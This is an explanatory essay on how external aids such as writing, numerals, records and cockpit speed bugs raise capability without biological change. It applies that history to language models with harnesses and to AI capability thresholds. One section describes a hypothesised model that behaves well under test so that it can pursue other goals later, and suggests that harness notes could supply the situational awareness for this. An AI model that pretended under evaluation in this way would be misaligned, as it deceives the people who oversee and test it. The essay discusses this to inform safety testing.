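# Writing, notation and other external aids to thought as gains in capability without biological change, and what they imply for AI thresholds

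## The claim that capability can grow while the brain stays the same

Cognitive artifacts are things people make, such as lists, maps and numeral systems, that store, display or operate on information for a thinker. They let people do things they could not do unaided, and most of this gain in capability came long after the human brain reached its present form. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now treat that history as a precedent, suggesting that notes and tools might make an AI system more capable without changing the system itself.

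An adult with ordinary schooling who multiplies 306 by 238 in her head first works out 306 × 8, which is 2,448, and has to remember it while she works out 306 × 30, which is 9,180. She adds the two and remembers the sum, 11,628, while she works out 306 × 200, then adds again. Many people lose a figure on the way and have to start over. With pencil and paper, she gets to 72,828 without much trouble. She deals with only a few digits and a carry at a time (six eights are 48, so she writes the 8 and carries the 4), and the partial products stay in their columns until she needs them.

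The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *Things that make us smart*, uses the same pair of numbers and says that multiplying them will require writing something down. He grants that a few people can do such calculations unaided, such as professional stage performers who extract cube roots, but only after years of practice and a great deal of memorization.

Nothing changed in the woman's brain between the two attempts that could account for the difference. But when she used the paper, she drew on years of school practice in reading numerals and setting out columns. Norman makes the same point about books, which are cognitive tools only for people who can read.

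### How late the aids came

The dates below are round figures, and archaeologists argue over some of them, but the order is not in doubt.

| What appeared | Approximate date | Share of the species' history since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomically modern humans, with skeletons much like those of people today | 300,000 years ago | all of it |
| Writing, in Mesopotamia | 3300 BCE | under 2% |
| Place-value numerals, in which a digit's position fixes its worth, in Babylonia (base 60) | 2000 BCE | about 1.3% |
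| Decimal place-value numerals with a zero, in India | by the 600s CE | about 0.5% |
| Printing with movable metal type, in Europe | 1450 CE | about 0.2% |

The starting date is the least certain. The braincase seems to have reached its present rounded shape later than 300,000 years ago, perhaps only within the last 100,000, but even then writing covers only about a twentieth of the time. Some aids are older than writing. Notched bones that may be tallies go back tens of thousands of years. The dates also mark when aids were invented, and the aids spread slowly. Norman notes that when Arabic numerals were new, only the most highly educated people could master them, and some opponents succeeded in having them prohibited. In 1900 most of the world's adults still could not read.

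Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, trace this history from speech to writing, printing and digital computing, and interpret it as a long transfer of mental work to things outside the head. In their account, each aid took over some mental burdens and left more room for planning and abstraction, without making people less capable when they lacked the aid. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1999), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, thinks, however, that the skills an artifact displaces may atrophy, while the skills of using it become highly developed.

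### Norman's definition and his two views of an aid

*Design principles for cognitive artifacts* (Norman, 1992) defines cognitive artifacts as devices that people design to hold, show or work on information, and so serve a "representational function". A shopping list holds information, a fuel gauge shows it and a calculator works on it. A 1991 version of the definition, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Artifacts* (Heersmink, 2013), adds that these devices affect human cognitive performance.

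The phrase "representational function" means that marks or objects stand for something else and that people can reason with them. Norman gives the example of a man who describes a car accident to his friends by moving objects around a tabletop, with two pencils as the cars and a paper clip as a dog. A friend can pick up one of the pencils and show what the driver should have done, which would be hard to do in words alone. But nobody can use a pencil to work out how far the car would skid, because the pencil doesn't have the car's mass or speed. A representation helps people answer a question only if it keeps the features that matter to that question, and otherwise it misleads them.

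Researchers disagree about what belongs in the category. Hutchins counts objects that people make to aid cognition, but points out that Micronesian navigators use the night sky much as other sailors use a compass. Heersmink excludes the stars because nobody made them, and excludes learned methods because they are techniques. By that definition, the woman needs both an artifact, the sheet of figures, and a technique, the method of columns she has learned, to do the multiplication.

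Norman gave two answers to the question of what an artifact such as a pencil does for its user, and *Designing for Instrument-Mediated Activity* (Béguin and Rabardel, 2000) credits him with naming them the "system view" and the "personal view". In the system view, an observer considers the person and the pencil together. The pair can reliably multiply three-digit numbers and the person alone cannot, so it is natural to say that the pencil has amplified her arithmetic. In the personal view, which is the user's own, her arithmetic ability is the same as before, but her task has changed. It is now a series of small products and additions, with the results written in front of her, and she could already do each of these steps.

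Hutchins puts the personal view in terms of memory. When he writes something down and reads it later, he says, he is using other skills to do the job of memory, and his memory itself has not grown. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a shopping list, which turns the hard job of recalling what to buy into the easier one of recognizing it on a page. Some philosophers go further and count a notebook as part of the mind, but Norman's distinction does not depend on that.

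Norman uses a game to show that a change of task can matter this much. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Player A has taken 8, 4 and 5, player B has taken 2 and 3, and it is B's turn. Most people have to search through sums to find the move. But the nine digits can also be written in a square, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal then adds up to 15, so the game becomes tic-tac-toe. A's 4 and 5 lie on a diagonal that ends at 6, so B must take the 6. The rules and the position are the same as before, but a person can now find the move by looking.

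The advantage depends on who is playing, because an aid that suits one kind of thinker can be a poor one for another. Norman adds that a computer program would find the arithmetic version easier, since it can add at once but would have to calculate whether three marks lie in a line.

An aid can also change a task for the worse, even when its features would lead an outside observer to expect an improvement. Béguin and Rabardel filmed a designer of electrical equipment doing the same job first with pencil and paper and then on a computer-aided design system. On paper he worked in five short cycles, each of which began with drawing and ended with checking and correction. On the computer he entered the design and corrected it in separate periods, three of each, because the software required exact entries while he was still unsure. His corrections then disrupted the file so badly that the automatic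 output no longer worked. The designers at his firm had already started drawing on paper first and typing in the result afterwards.

Safety tests need the system view because they measure output. The personal view explains why the gain is uneven. An aid helps where it turns a task into steps that its user can already take, and there is no reason to expect an equal gain elsewhere.

### Models, weights and harnesses

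Zhou and colleagues apply Norman's account to language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time, including the user's question, any documents supplied and its own answer so far. Once a session ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless other software has stored a record and puts it back into the window.

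A harness, also called a scaffold, is software that manages a model's context, keeps notes between sessions, gives the model access to tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and calls it repeatedly until the job is done. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that has to add a feature to a large software project. Without a harness, the project's layout, the team's conventions and the state of the work all have to fit into one fragile prompt. With a harness, stored notes provide the background, written instructions set out the conventions, tool calls follow fixed formats, and the harness checks the results and handles failures. The model's weights may be the same in both cases.

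The model's unaided capability is what it can do without external records or tools, and its aided capability is what it can do with a stated set of them. The same terms apply to the woman without and with her pencil. Zhou and colleagues hold that many of the largest gains in the reliability of practical systems come from changes around the model, while the model itself stays the same. This claim is their interpretation of the field, based on reviewing other people's systems, rather than a measurement.

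### Two meanings of "threshold"

In AI safety, "threshold" can mean a cutoff set in a company policy or law. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. People choose these thresholds and can change them.

"Threshold" can also mean a point at which models supposedly change. On this theory, the most dangerous dispositions, above all a disposition to deceive the people in charge, appear only once a model has both situational awareness and long-horizon agency. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and whether someone is testing it. Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal over a long time through many steps that depend on one another.

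To behave well under test in order to behave badly later, a model needs both situational awareness and long-horizon agency. Situational awareness lets it tell the test from real use. Long-horizon agency lets it behave well now for the sake of a later goal and keep to that plan in the meantime. A model that lacks either ability may still do harm, through error or because a user asks for it, but it cannot carry out this kind of pretence. Once a model has both, its good behavior under test may be either sincere or a pretence, and good results from earlier, weaker models do little to settle which.

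Nobody can choose where that level lies, if it exists. A regulator can only set a threshold in a rule and hope it is low enough.

### The argument from precedent

The human history, the comparison with models and the worry about thresholds fit together into one argument:

1. Human brains stayed much the same over the period in which writing, place-value numerals and print appeared.
2. Human capability rose greatly over that period, and it rose through external aids.
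3. A language model stands to its harness as a brain stands to its aids.
4. A threshold set on the unaided model therefore misses capability that the aids supply.

The conclusion applies to either kind of threshold. A model might score below a threshold set by a rule when tested by itself and above it when tested with a good harness. A model might also lack situational awareness or long-horizon agency by itself but gain some of it from a file of notes about where it is running and what it did yesterday.

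Each of the four claims can fail separately. The claim that brains stayed the same is doubtful if learning to read and calculate reshapes a brain so much within one lifetime that "the same brain" is the wrong description. Even if brains did stay the same, external aids may get too much credit, since populations, trade and schooling grew over the same centuries. Norman lists cooperation between people alongside tools of thought as a source of human ability. He says that oral cultures have no advanced mathematics because they lack the artifacts for it, but he also says in the same passage that they have less formal schooling, which could be another cause.

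The comparison between a harness and a person's aids might fail even if the account of human gains is entirely correct. Practicing with pencil and paper changes a person, but using a harness doesn't change a model's weights. Training has also already put a great deal of the written record into those weights, whereas a brain contains none of it at birth.

The conclusion about thresholds fails if testers already give the model a good harness, or if the aids raise abilities other than the ones the threshold concerns. It could also prove true without support from human history, because anyone with access to a model can compare its scores with and without its tools.

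## Records as memory outside the head

According to the argument from precedent, external aids greatly increased human capability. The simplest such aid is a record, a mark that its maker might read a minute later or a stranger might read five hundred years later. The evidence is weaker for longer gaps, because psychologists can run experiments that last minutes but not centuries.

### Lists and short-term memory

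Few people can hear ten random letters once and repeat them in the right order. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, played lists of two to ten letters to 114 people, who relied on memory alone in one block of trials and could use pen and paper if they wanted to in the other. They did better with pen and paper, mostly on the longer lists. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, found the same pattern with 158 students.

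A written record such as a shopping list lets a person recognize items instead of recalling them. This is an example of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means doing something physical, such as writing, to reduce mental work.

Chiappe and colleagues describe a model by the psychologist Sam Gilbert in which people weigh two drawbacks. Keeping an item in the head leaves less room for others, and writing it down takes a little time and effort. People should therefore write more when lists are long, which they do, and less when the record is inconvenient to use. In an experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues, participants copied a colored pattern that they could see only by opening a window on the screen. When the researchers made the window slow to open, people looked less often, relied more on memory and copied less well.

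It isn't clear who gains most from writing things down. Morrison and Richmond expected people with poor memories to write more and to benefit more, but found neither. A later experiment by Richmond and colleagues found that, on long lists, the benefit was larger for people with less working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

### Speeds in a cockpit

A pilot landing an airliner has a harder version of the problem, because she needs several numbers at particular moments and is busy when she needs them. Hutchins's 1995 paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* follows those numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. He drew on an airline's operations manual and on more than 100 flights that he observed from various cockpits.

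An airliner's wing suits fast flight. To fly slowly, the crew has to enlarge it by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, and below it the airplane comes too close to a stall, in which the wing no longer holds it up. The crew can't extend everything early, because fast air strains the panels. They therefore have to make each change near a particular speed, which depends on the airplane's weight that day.

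The crew deals with this as follows:

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the airplane's weight from a gauge. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds.
2. He opens a booklet of printed cards at the one for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128.
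3. He reads the speeds aloud and his colleague repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, which pilots call speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of his or her own airspeed dial.
4. Ten to fifteen minutes later, as the airplane slows, the pilot who is flying watches the needle. When it nears a bug, she calls for the next setting and her colleague moves the handle.
5. On the final approach a fifth marker, an orange one, shows the target speed. The pilot who is not flying calls out whenever the speed strays more than five knots from it.

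In the last two steps the pilots do not have to recall a speed, or even read one off the scale, because they can see whether a needle is near a mark. They also use the orange marker in a way its designers never planned. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar Boeing instrument told Hutchins that those specifications do not include the width of the base.

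The markers also let the pilots look up the speeds in a quiet period and use them in a busy one, and a marker stays in place if a radio call interrupts them. By then the same speeds are on the card and on two dials, and both pilots have heard them, so a mistake in one place probably won't match the others. The card also shows the weight it applies to, and it usually sits a few inches below the gauge.

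Hutchins objects to calling the bugs a memory aid. He says they do "nothing to alter the memory of the pilots", and that the cockpit as a whole does the remembering. This is close to Norman's personal view, in which the aid changes the task and leaves the user's ability alone. Users may not distinguish a change in the task from a change in their ability. Chiappe and colleagues found that students rated their own short-term memory lower when they had just done the letter task without paper.

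Pilots still need some memory of their own. They have to know what each bug means and hold a number in mind while they slide a marker to it, which is probably when they make their most common error, swapping two digits. Hutchins did not measure how much the bugs help. Nearly every crew sets them on every flight, so he had no crews without them to compare. His paper explains how a record can serve as memory, but experiments are needed to measure the gain.

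### Saving one list to learn another

Storing information in a record should free some of a person's memory for other things. The psychologists Storm and Stone (2015) tested this with computer files in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, and their manuscript *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* gives the details.

Twenty students each completed six rounds. In each round, they studied a file of ten common nouns for 20 seconds. In three rounds they then saved the file to a folder, knowing they could study it again before being tested on it, and in the other three they closed it without saving. In every round, they next studied a second file of ten nouns for 20 seconds, counted backwards in threes for another 20, and then said as many words from the second file as they could. They recalled 43% of the second file after saving the first and 33% after closing it unsaved, a difference of ten percentage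 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 17).

Stone and Storm think that students who expected to see the first list again stopped keeping it in mind and gave more attention to the second. To test this, they told another 48 students that saving sometimes fails. For half of them, every saved file opened normally, and they recalled 39% of the second list after saving the first and 30% after not saving it. The other half got an error message whenever they tried to reopen a file, and they recalled 35% whether or not they had saved. A press release, the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, attributes the loss of this benefit to the warning. According to the manuscript, though, both groups heard the warning, so the failures themselves seem to have made the difference.

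In a third experiment, half of the 40 students had a first list of two words and the other half had one of eight. Saving the two-word list made no difference to how much of the second list students recalled (48% against 49%). Students with the eight-word list recalled 44% of the second list when they had saved the first and 30% when they had not. Once saved, an eight-word list interfered with recall of the next list only slightly more than a two-word list did.

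The British Psychological Society reports that the two psychologists also considered another explanation, that saving marks a break between the lists and so keeps people from mixing them up. That can't be the full explanation, because the students with the bad folder also saved and gained nothing.

These are small groups of students, but later work supports the results. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed*, report that the effect also occurs when people write the words down instead of using a computer, and when they save only part of the list. Runge and colleagues found that students who had saved a list also did better on arithmetic problems afterwards.

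Other kinds of saving don't have this effect. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven experiments in which 892 students looked at artworks and took screenshots of some. The students remembered the captured works worse than the ones they had only looked at, and they showed no consistent benefit on anything else, including arithmetic and memory for later pictures. In most of the experiments nobody had asked them to memorize the artworks, so they probably weren't rehearsing them, and a screenshot would have saved them little effort.

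### Accounts that run for years

Over longer periods, people forget that they had anything to remember. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* begins with the example of a doctor's appointment two weeks away, which most people would put in a calendar. In a study that Chiappe and colleagues cite, people told to set reminders were more likely to complete later tasks on time.

A calendar serves one person's plans, but a debt involves two people, who each have reasons to remember it differently. Even if both had perfect memories, they couldn't prove to a third person what they had agreed. A written contract with witnesses lets them do that. So records make some long commitments possible that no improvement in memory would.

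The oldest known writing came out of accounting. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, in *Before Writing* (1992), traced it to small clay tokens, such as cones, spheres and discs, that people in the Near East made from about 8000 BCE. In her account, each shape stood for a quantity of some good, such as grain or oil. In the fourth millennium BCE, officials began to seal sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls, which protected the record from tampering but hid it. So before closing a ball, they pressed the tokens into its wet surface. People could then read the record from the outside, which made the tokens inside unnecessary, and flat tablets with the same marks replaced the balls.

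Specialists dispute much of this. Balls whose outside marks match the tokens inside are rare. Many early tokens were found in places that don't show how they were used, and some could be gaming pieces. The more elaborate tokens, which Schmandt-Besserat matched with later written signs, date mostly from about the time writing appeared, so writing may not have developed from them. The archaeologist Paul Zimansky pointed out that the token she read as "sheep" is strangely rare for a region full of sheep. Her case is stronger for the number signs, since the oldest ones look like the impressions of simple tokens.

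The purpose of the first tablets is less controversial. *Archaic Bookkeeping* (Nissen, Damerow and Englund, 1993) describes several thousand tablets from the city of Uruk and nearby sites, dating from the last centuries of the fourth millennium BCE. Roughly 85% are administrative records of rations, herds, fields and deliveries. Most of the others are lists of words that trainee scribes copied. Stories and letters came centuries later. One tablet records about 135,000 liters of barley over 37 months, with the name or title of the official responsible. Without a written record, an official could hardly have accounted for that much grain over three years, and his superiors could hardly have checked him.

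By about 2050 BCE, state scribes in southern Mesopotamia were continuing accounts from year to year. They charged a foreman with the days of labor his workers owed, credited him with the work they did, and carried any shortfall into the next period. If a foreman died in debt, his household could inherit the debt. In private loans of the following centuries, the lender kept a tablet naming the witnesses, and the parties broke it once the borrower had paid.

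The tablets needed trained scribes to write them and officials to enforce them, so they account for only part of the gain in capability. They also added a burden, because a foreman's shortfall might have been forgotten if nobody had written it down.

### Comparing, correcting and adding

People can compare a record with what they know, correct it and add to it even after those who made it are dead. The anthropologist Jack Goody built his account of writing on this. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), he and the literary scholar Ian Watt gave an example from Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials wrote down a story in which the founder of Gonja had seven sons, one for each of its divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and the founder in the story had five sons. People had changed the story to match the present, probably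 without noticing, and the change was discovered only because the officials had written down the earlier version.

In *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), Goody argued that a reader can compare two statements made years apart and see that they disagree, which a listener can seldom do. If readers also write down their objections, the next reader can start from those, and criticism accumulates. The evidence is mixed on how much this changes the way individuals reason.

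Critics of writing have argued the reverse. Norman discusses Plato's account of Socrates, who complained that a book gives the same answer whatever anyone asks it and feared that readers would accept what they read without questioning it. Norman replies that readers in the late Middle Ages did question books, which Socrates had thought impossible. Their teachers trained them to question a text sentence by sentence, and they filled margins with comments and debated books in groups. If people now read too quickly to do this, he says, the fault is theirs and not the book's. On either view, a book gives readers something to compare and correct, but they have to do the comparing and correcting themselves.

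Printing should have strengthened the effect, because many people could now work from identical copies. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that didn't. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew 60 percentage points faster. They had not been growing faster before, which suggests that printers hadn't simply picked the places with the best prospects. As a further check, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, because cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects. This is good evidence that presses helped cities grow. But Dittmar measured population, which can grow because printing brings in trade and migrants, whether or not anyone is correcting earlier work.

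Laboratory studies can observe this accumulation directly on a small scale. In *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2009), Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had people make paper planes in small groups, with newcomers replacing members one at a time. Some newcomers could watch others fold, some could ask for advice, and some could only look at finished planes and see how far they had flown. Later planes flew farther than earlier ones, even in the groups where newcomers saw only finished planes. So people can pick up an improvement from an object without a teacher. But paper planes are unusually easy to copy because the folds are visible. Helen Wasielewski (2014) used an unfamiliar task in which the finished product revealed little about how it was made, and people improved on earlier work only when they could watch it being done.

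### Reciters and knotted cords

Written records may not be the only way to carry knowledge accurately across generations. Indian priests seem to have passed on the Rigveda, a collection of more than a thousand hymns, for many centuries by voice alone. They learn each line in several patterns as well as straight through. In one pattern, a reciter says the first two words in order, then in reverse, then in order again, before doing the same with the second and third words. A slip in one version can be caught because it won't match the others.

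Goody doubted that anyone could have managed this without a written text in the background, but most scholars of the Vedas disagree. Other oral traditions are much looser. Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales* (1960) describes Yugoslav epic singers who swore that they repeated a song word for word, although recordings showed large differences between performances. Exact oral transmission is possible, but it requires years of training in methods designed to prevent changes. It does little for someone who wants to compare two accounts and improve on both.

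Norman extends his claim about oral cultures and mathematics to large-scale commercial records. The Inca state helps test what kind of artifact such records need. In the early 1500s it governed perhaps ten million people along some 4,000 kilometers of the Andes without a script of the familiar kind. It used khipus, sets of knotted cords that hang from a main cord. Leland Locke showed in 1912 that the knots on many khipus are decimal numbers. Clusters of knots at different heights stand for units, tens and hundreds, and an empty space stands for zero.

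Specialist keepers made and read the khipus, which held counts of people, labor and stores. Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine (2005) studied a group from Puruchuco, near modern Lima, and found that totals from some khipus reappeared on others, which suggests that officials sent local accounts to a higher office. Some surviving khipus don't fit the numerical pattern. They may hold names or stories, but nobody can read them yet.

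The Inca therefore show that a large state can function without writing. It may still need records, since Inca officials used khipu cords for much of what officials in Uruk used tablets for. Goody said texts let people compare and correct earlier thought, but we cannot tell whether khipus did the same while so many remain unread.

### The Artifact Reduction Theorem

Footprints, tablets and speed bugs all let people get by with less memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to quantify how much less in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program called the agent takes actions, receives observations and occasional rewards, and gradually learns which actions lead to rewards. Oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and H is its history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done.

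An observation *o* is an artifact, in their definition, if seeing it guarantees that the agent saw some other observation *o′* at an earlier step. In terms of probability, there is a step s before t such that

P(Oₛ = *o′* | Oₜ = *o*) = 1.

In one example, a reader called Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she finds a folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before.

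The theorem concerns mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that a history H has m observations, where m is more than 1, and that at least one of them is an artifact. Then there is a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, for which

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′).

In words, an agent can drop one observation and still predict the next one exactly as well.

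To prove it, Martin and colleagues take H and remove *o′*, the earlier observation that the artifact points to. A standard rule splits the information in the full history into two parts:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₛ | H′).

The last term is the information *o′* adds to the rest of the history. The rest includes the artifact, which determines *o′*, so the term is zero and the two histories are equally informative. If a history contains k artifacts that each determine a different earlier observation, the agent can drop k observations.

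This is close to common sense, since people don't have to remember what they can work out from something in front of them. The theorem makes the idea exact, but the result is modest. It establishes a saving of one observation per artifact, and it doesn't show that an agent will ever learn to use that saving.

The definition also requires complete certainty. If one folded corner in a thousand came from rough handling in the shop, a folded page would no longer be an artifact and the theorem would not apply, though Alice would lose almost nothing by trusting the fold. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave records that are only partly reliable for future work. These include nearly all real records, since scribes make mistakes and people forge contracts.

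### Learners on a grid

The experiments test whether agents need less capacity when they can see marks. An agent moves around a 13 by 13 grid to find a goal it cannot see. Each cell has its own faint pattern of random specks, and the agent sees only the patch around it. It gets one point each time it reaches the goal, then starts again.

The simpler of two kinds of learner estimates the value of each possible move by adding up the pixels it sees, each multiplied by a weight. It has one weight per pixel for each move. With 16 weights it takes in a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and with 64 a patch of 8 by 8. Martin and colleagues ran each size 30 times on a blank floor and 30 times on floors with various marks. These are the average total scores:

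| What was on the floor | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 |
| The shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 |
| A path eight steps longer than the shortest | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 |
| A misleading path, which veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 |
| A random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 |
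| Landmarks, such as circles and squares | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 |
| The agent's own trail, which fades | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 |

Martin and colleagues say that an agent has moved some of its memory outside itself if it does at least as well with marks as a larger agent does without them. A learner with 16 weights per move passed this test when it could see the shortest path, scoring more than three times as high as one with 64 weights and a blank floor. Nobody had programmed the smaller learner to follow the path or rewarded it for doing so.

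The other marks helped the smallest learner much less, and the random path didn't help it at all. The second kind of learner was a neural network. Networks of every size scored somewhat higher with the misleading path than without it, but never by enough to show that a smaller network had beaten a larger one.

Even a misleading path helped the simpler learners with 64 weights or more. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents do more than follow lines. Any mark probably helps by making the cells easier to tell apart, which is hard with 169 speckled cells. Part of the gain, then, comes from recognizing locations more easily rather than from having a record of the past.

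The fading trail, unlike the drawn path, is a record of what the agent did, but it helped far less. It passed the test at only one size, where a learner with 256 weights and a trail beat one with 400 weights and a blank floor. Even that learner was easy to beat, because on a blank floor it happened to do worse than the one with 256 weights. A trail of the agent's early wandering mostly shows where it got lost, whereas somebody who already knew the way drew the shortest path.

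Martin and colleagues suggest that current designs may already be good enough for human-level performance if paired with the right environment. Their experiments can't show this for a language model that keeps notes in a file, because every learner on the grid was adjusting its weights while the marks were in view. None had to use a record with its weights fixed.

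## How notation changes the cost of a calculation

How hard it is to calculate with a recorded number depends partly on the notation, which is the system of written marks and the rules for combining and transforming them. Changing the notation doesn't change the number, so any change in difficulty comes from the marks and from what a person has learned to do with them.

### The same information at a different cost

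Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a person can infer everything in each from the other. Informationally equivalent representations are also computationally equivalent if anything quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. Larkin and Simon admit that "quick" and "easy" aren't precise terms.

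Nine tally strokes, the decimal numeral 9 and the binary numeral 1001 carry the same information, but a reader can tell that the number is odd from the last digit of 9 or 1001, and has to count or pair off the tally strokes. Tallies are better for adding, because a person only has to put two groups of strokes together, whereas adding the numerals 9 and 7 requires remembering that they make 16. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm (2010), in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, use comparisons like these to argue that notations can be ranked only for a particular task and a particular user. Norman's digit game, for example, is much easier to play as tic-tac-toe but easier to describe over the telephone as numbers.

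Marks are only useful to a reader who has learned how to use them. Larkin and Simon observe that a person who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic will struggle with the same Russian in Roman letters, even if he reads English every day. They say physics students "refuse to draw diagrams" for the same reason, since a diagram is largely useless to students who haven't learned to draw conclusions from it.

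Much of the effort that notation saves trained readers is the effort of searching. The facts needed for the next step may be far apart in a list of sentences, but they are often side by side in a diagram. A drawing can also show things that a text leaves out. A geometry problem may describe two parallel lines and a third that crosses them without mentioning angles, but anyone who draws the lines will see eight of them. Sums in columns have a similar advantage, because the digits to add next are one above the other.

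### One sum in two notations

The sum 112 + 3,920 is CXII + MMMDCCCCXX in Roman numerals. This is the additive form, in which every symbol has a fixed value and the reader adds the values (I is 1, V is 5, X is 10, L is 50, C is 100, D is 500 and M is 1,000). Forms like IV for 4 became standard later.

To add the Roman numbers, a person can work as follows:

1. Copy out the symbols of both numbers together, largest first: MMM D CCCCC XXX II.
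2. Exchange the five Cs for a D: MMM DD XXX II.
3. Exchange the two Ds for an M: MMMM XXX II, which is 4,032.

In Hindu-Arabic numerals, the digits 0 to 9, she adds the columns from right to left. The units give 2 + 0 = 2 and the tens 1 + 2 = 3. The hundreds give 1 + 9 = 10, so she writes 0 and carries 1, and the thousands give 3 + 1 = 4.

| | Roman | Hindu-Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the two numbers | 14 | 7 |
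| Symbols in the answer | 9 | 4 |
| What she must know to add any such numbers | 6 exchanges, such as five Cs for a D | 45 sums of two digits from 1 to 9, and how to treat zeros and carries |
| Work in this sum | 14 symbols copied, 2 exchanges | 4 columns added, 1 carry |

The Roman method takes more writing, but a person can use it without knowing what 9 and 1 make, as long as she can recognize the symbols and count up to five. The Hindu-Arabic method is shorter because its user has already memorized the addition table, probably over a year or two of school. De Cruz and colleagues report that columns and carries are also the main difficulties for children learning it.

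### What a reader sees and what she must remember

In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1993) try to explain such differences for number systems in general, comparing the systems at four levels.

At the most basic level, number systems differ in their number of dimensions, meaning the separate features that carry a number's value. A heap of counting stones has one, the quantity of stones. Hindu-Arabic numerals have two, shape and position. In 447, the shape of the middle digit means "four" and its position means "tens". Roman and Babylonian numerals have three, because they also build each digit from smaller groups, as VII does with a five and two ones. Extra dimensions keep numbers short. Counting ten times as many sheep takes ten times as many stones, but only one more Hindu-Arabic digit.

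At the next level, systems with equally many dimensions may use different physical features for them. Here is the number 447 in six systems:

| System | How 447 looks | Marks | What shows "how many" | What shows the unit, such as tens or hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting stones | 447 stones | 447 | quantity | no larger units |
| Egyptian | 4 coils, 4 arches, 7 strokes | 15 | quantity | shape |
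| Greek alphabetic | υμζ | 3 | shape | the same shape |
| Hindu-Arabic | 447 | 3 | shape | position |
| Roman | CCCCXXXXVII | 11 | quantity and shape | shape |
| Babylonian (base 60) | 7 wedges, then 2 hooks and 7 wedges | 16 | quantity and shape | position |

Zhang and Norman think this level matters most. A person can see that seven strokes are more than four, but nothing about the shapes 7 and 4 shows which is larger, so the reader has to remember the amount each shape stands for. Position is different, because anyone can see that one digit is further left than another.

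The last two levels are the base and the symbols. A larger base makes numbers shorter but the tables longer. In base 10 there are 45 different products of two digits from 1 to 9, while in base 60, with digits from 1 to 59, there are 1,770. Base 2 has almost nothing to memorize, but 447 becomes 110111111. The choice of symbols mainly affects reading and writing.

To see what this means for a calculation, Zhang and Norman split the multiplication of two single terms into five steps. For 40 × 300 they are:

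1. Find the power of ten in each number. It is 1 for 40, which is four tens, and 2 for 300, which is three hundreds.
2. Add the powers: 1 + 2 = 3.
3. Find the basic values, 4 and 3.
4. Multiply them: 4 × 3 = 12.
5. Attach the power to the product: 12 × 10³ = 12,000.

With Hindu-Arabic numerals, a person can read what she needs for steps 1, 2 and 5 from positions on the page. She has to remember the values of the digits and the product 4 × 3. (One sentence of the paper lists step 4 instead of step 5, apparently by mistake, since the next sentences treat step 4 as a matter of memory.) In Greek the same problem is μ × τ. The shape of μ shows neither the four nor the tens in its value, so all five steps depend on memory. Zhang and Norman conclude that Hindu-Arabic numerals are more efficient for multiplication.

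This is an analysis on paper, and they didn't time anyone. The one informal trial that De Cruz and colleagues found is evidence against it. The historian Paul Tannery practised calculating with Greek numerals and reported in 1882 that it took little longer than with modern ones. He was one man, presumably with an unusual liking for the subject, and he gave few details. But once a person knows the 27 Greek letters well, recalling them may take very little effort.

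The analysis also assumes that everyone multiplies by the same method. By Zhang and Norman's rule, Egyptian numerals would let the eye help only with step 3. But Egyptian scribes mostly multiplied by repeated doubling, which needs no multiplication table, and a scribe could easily double a number by writing each group of marks twice.

### Arithmetic with Roman numerals

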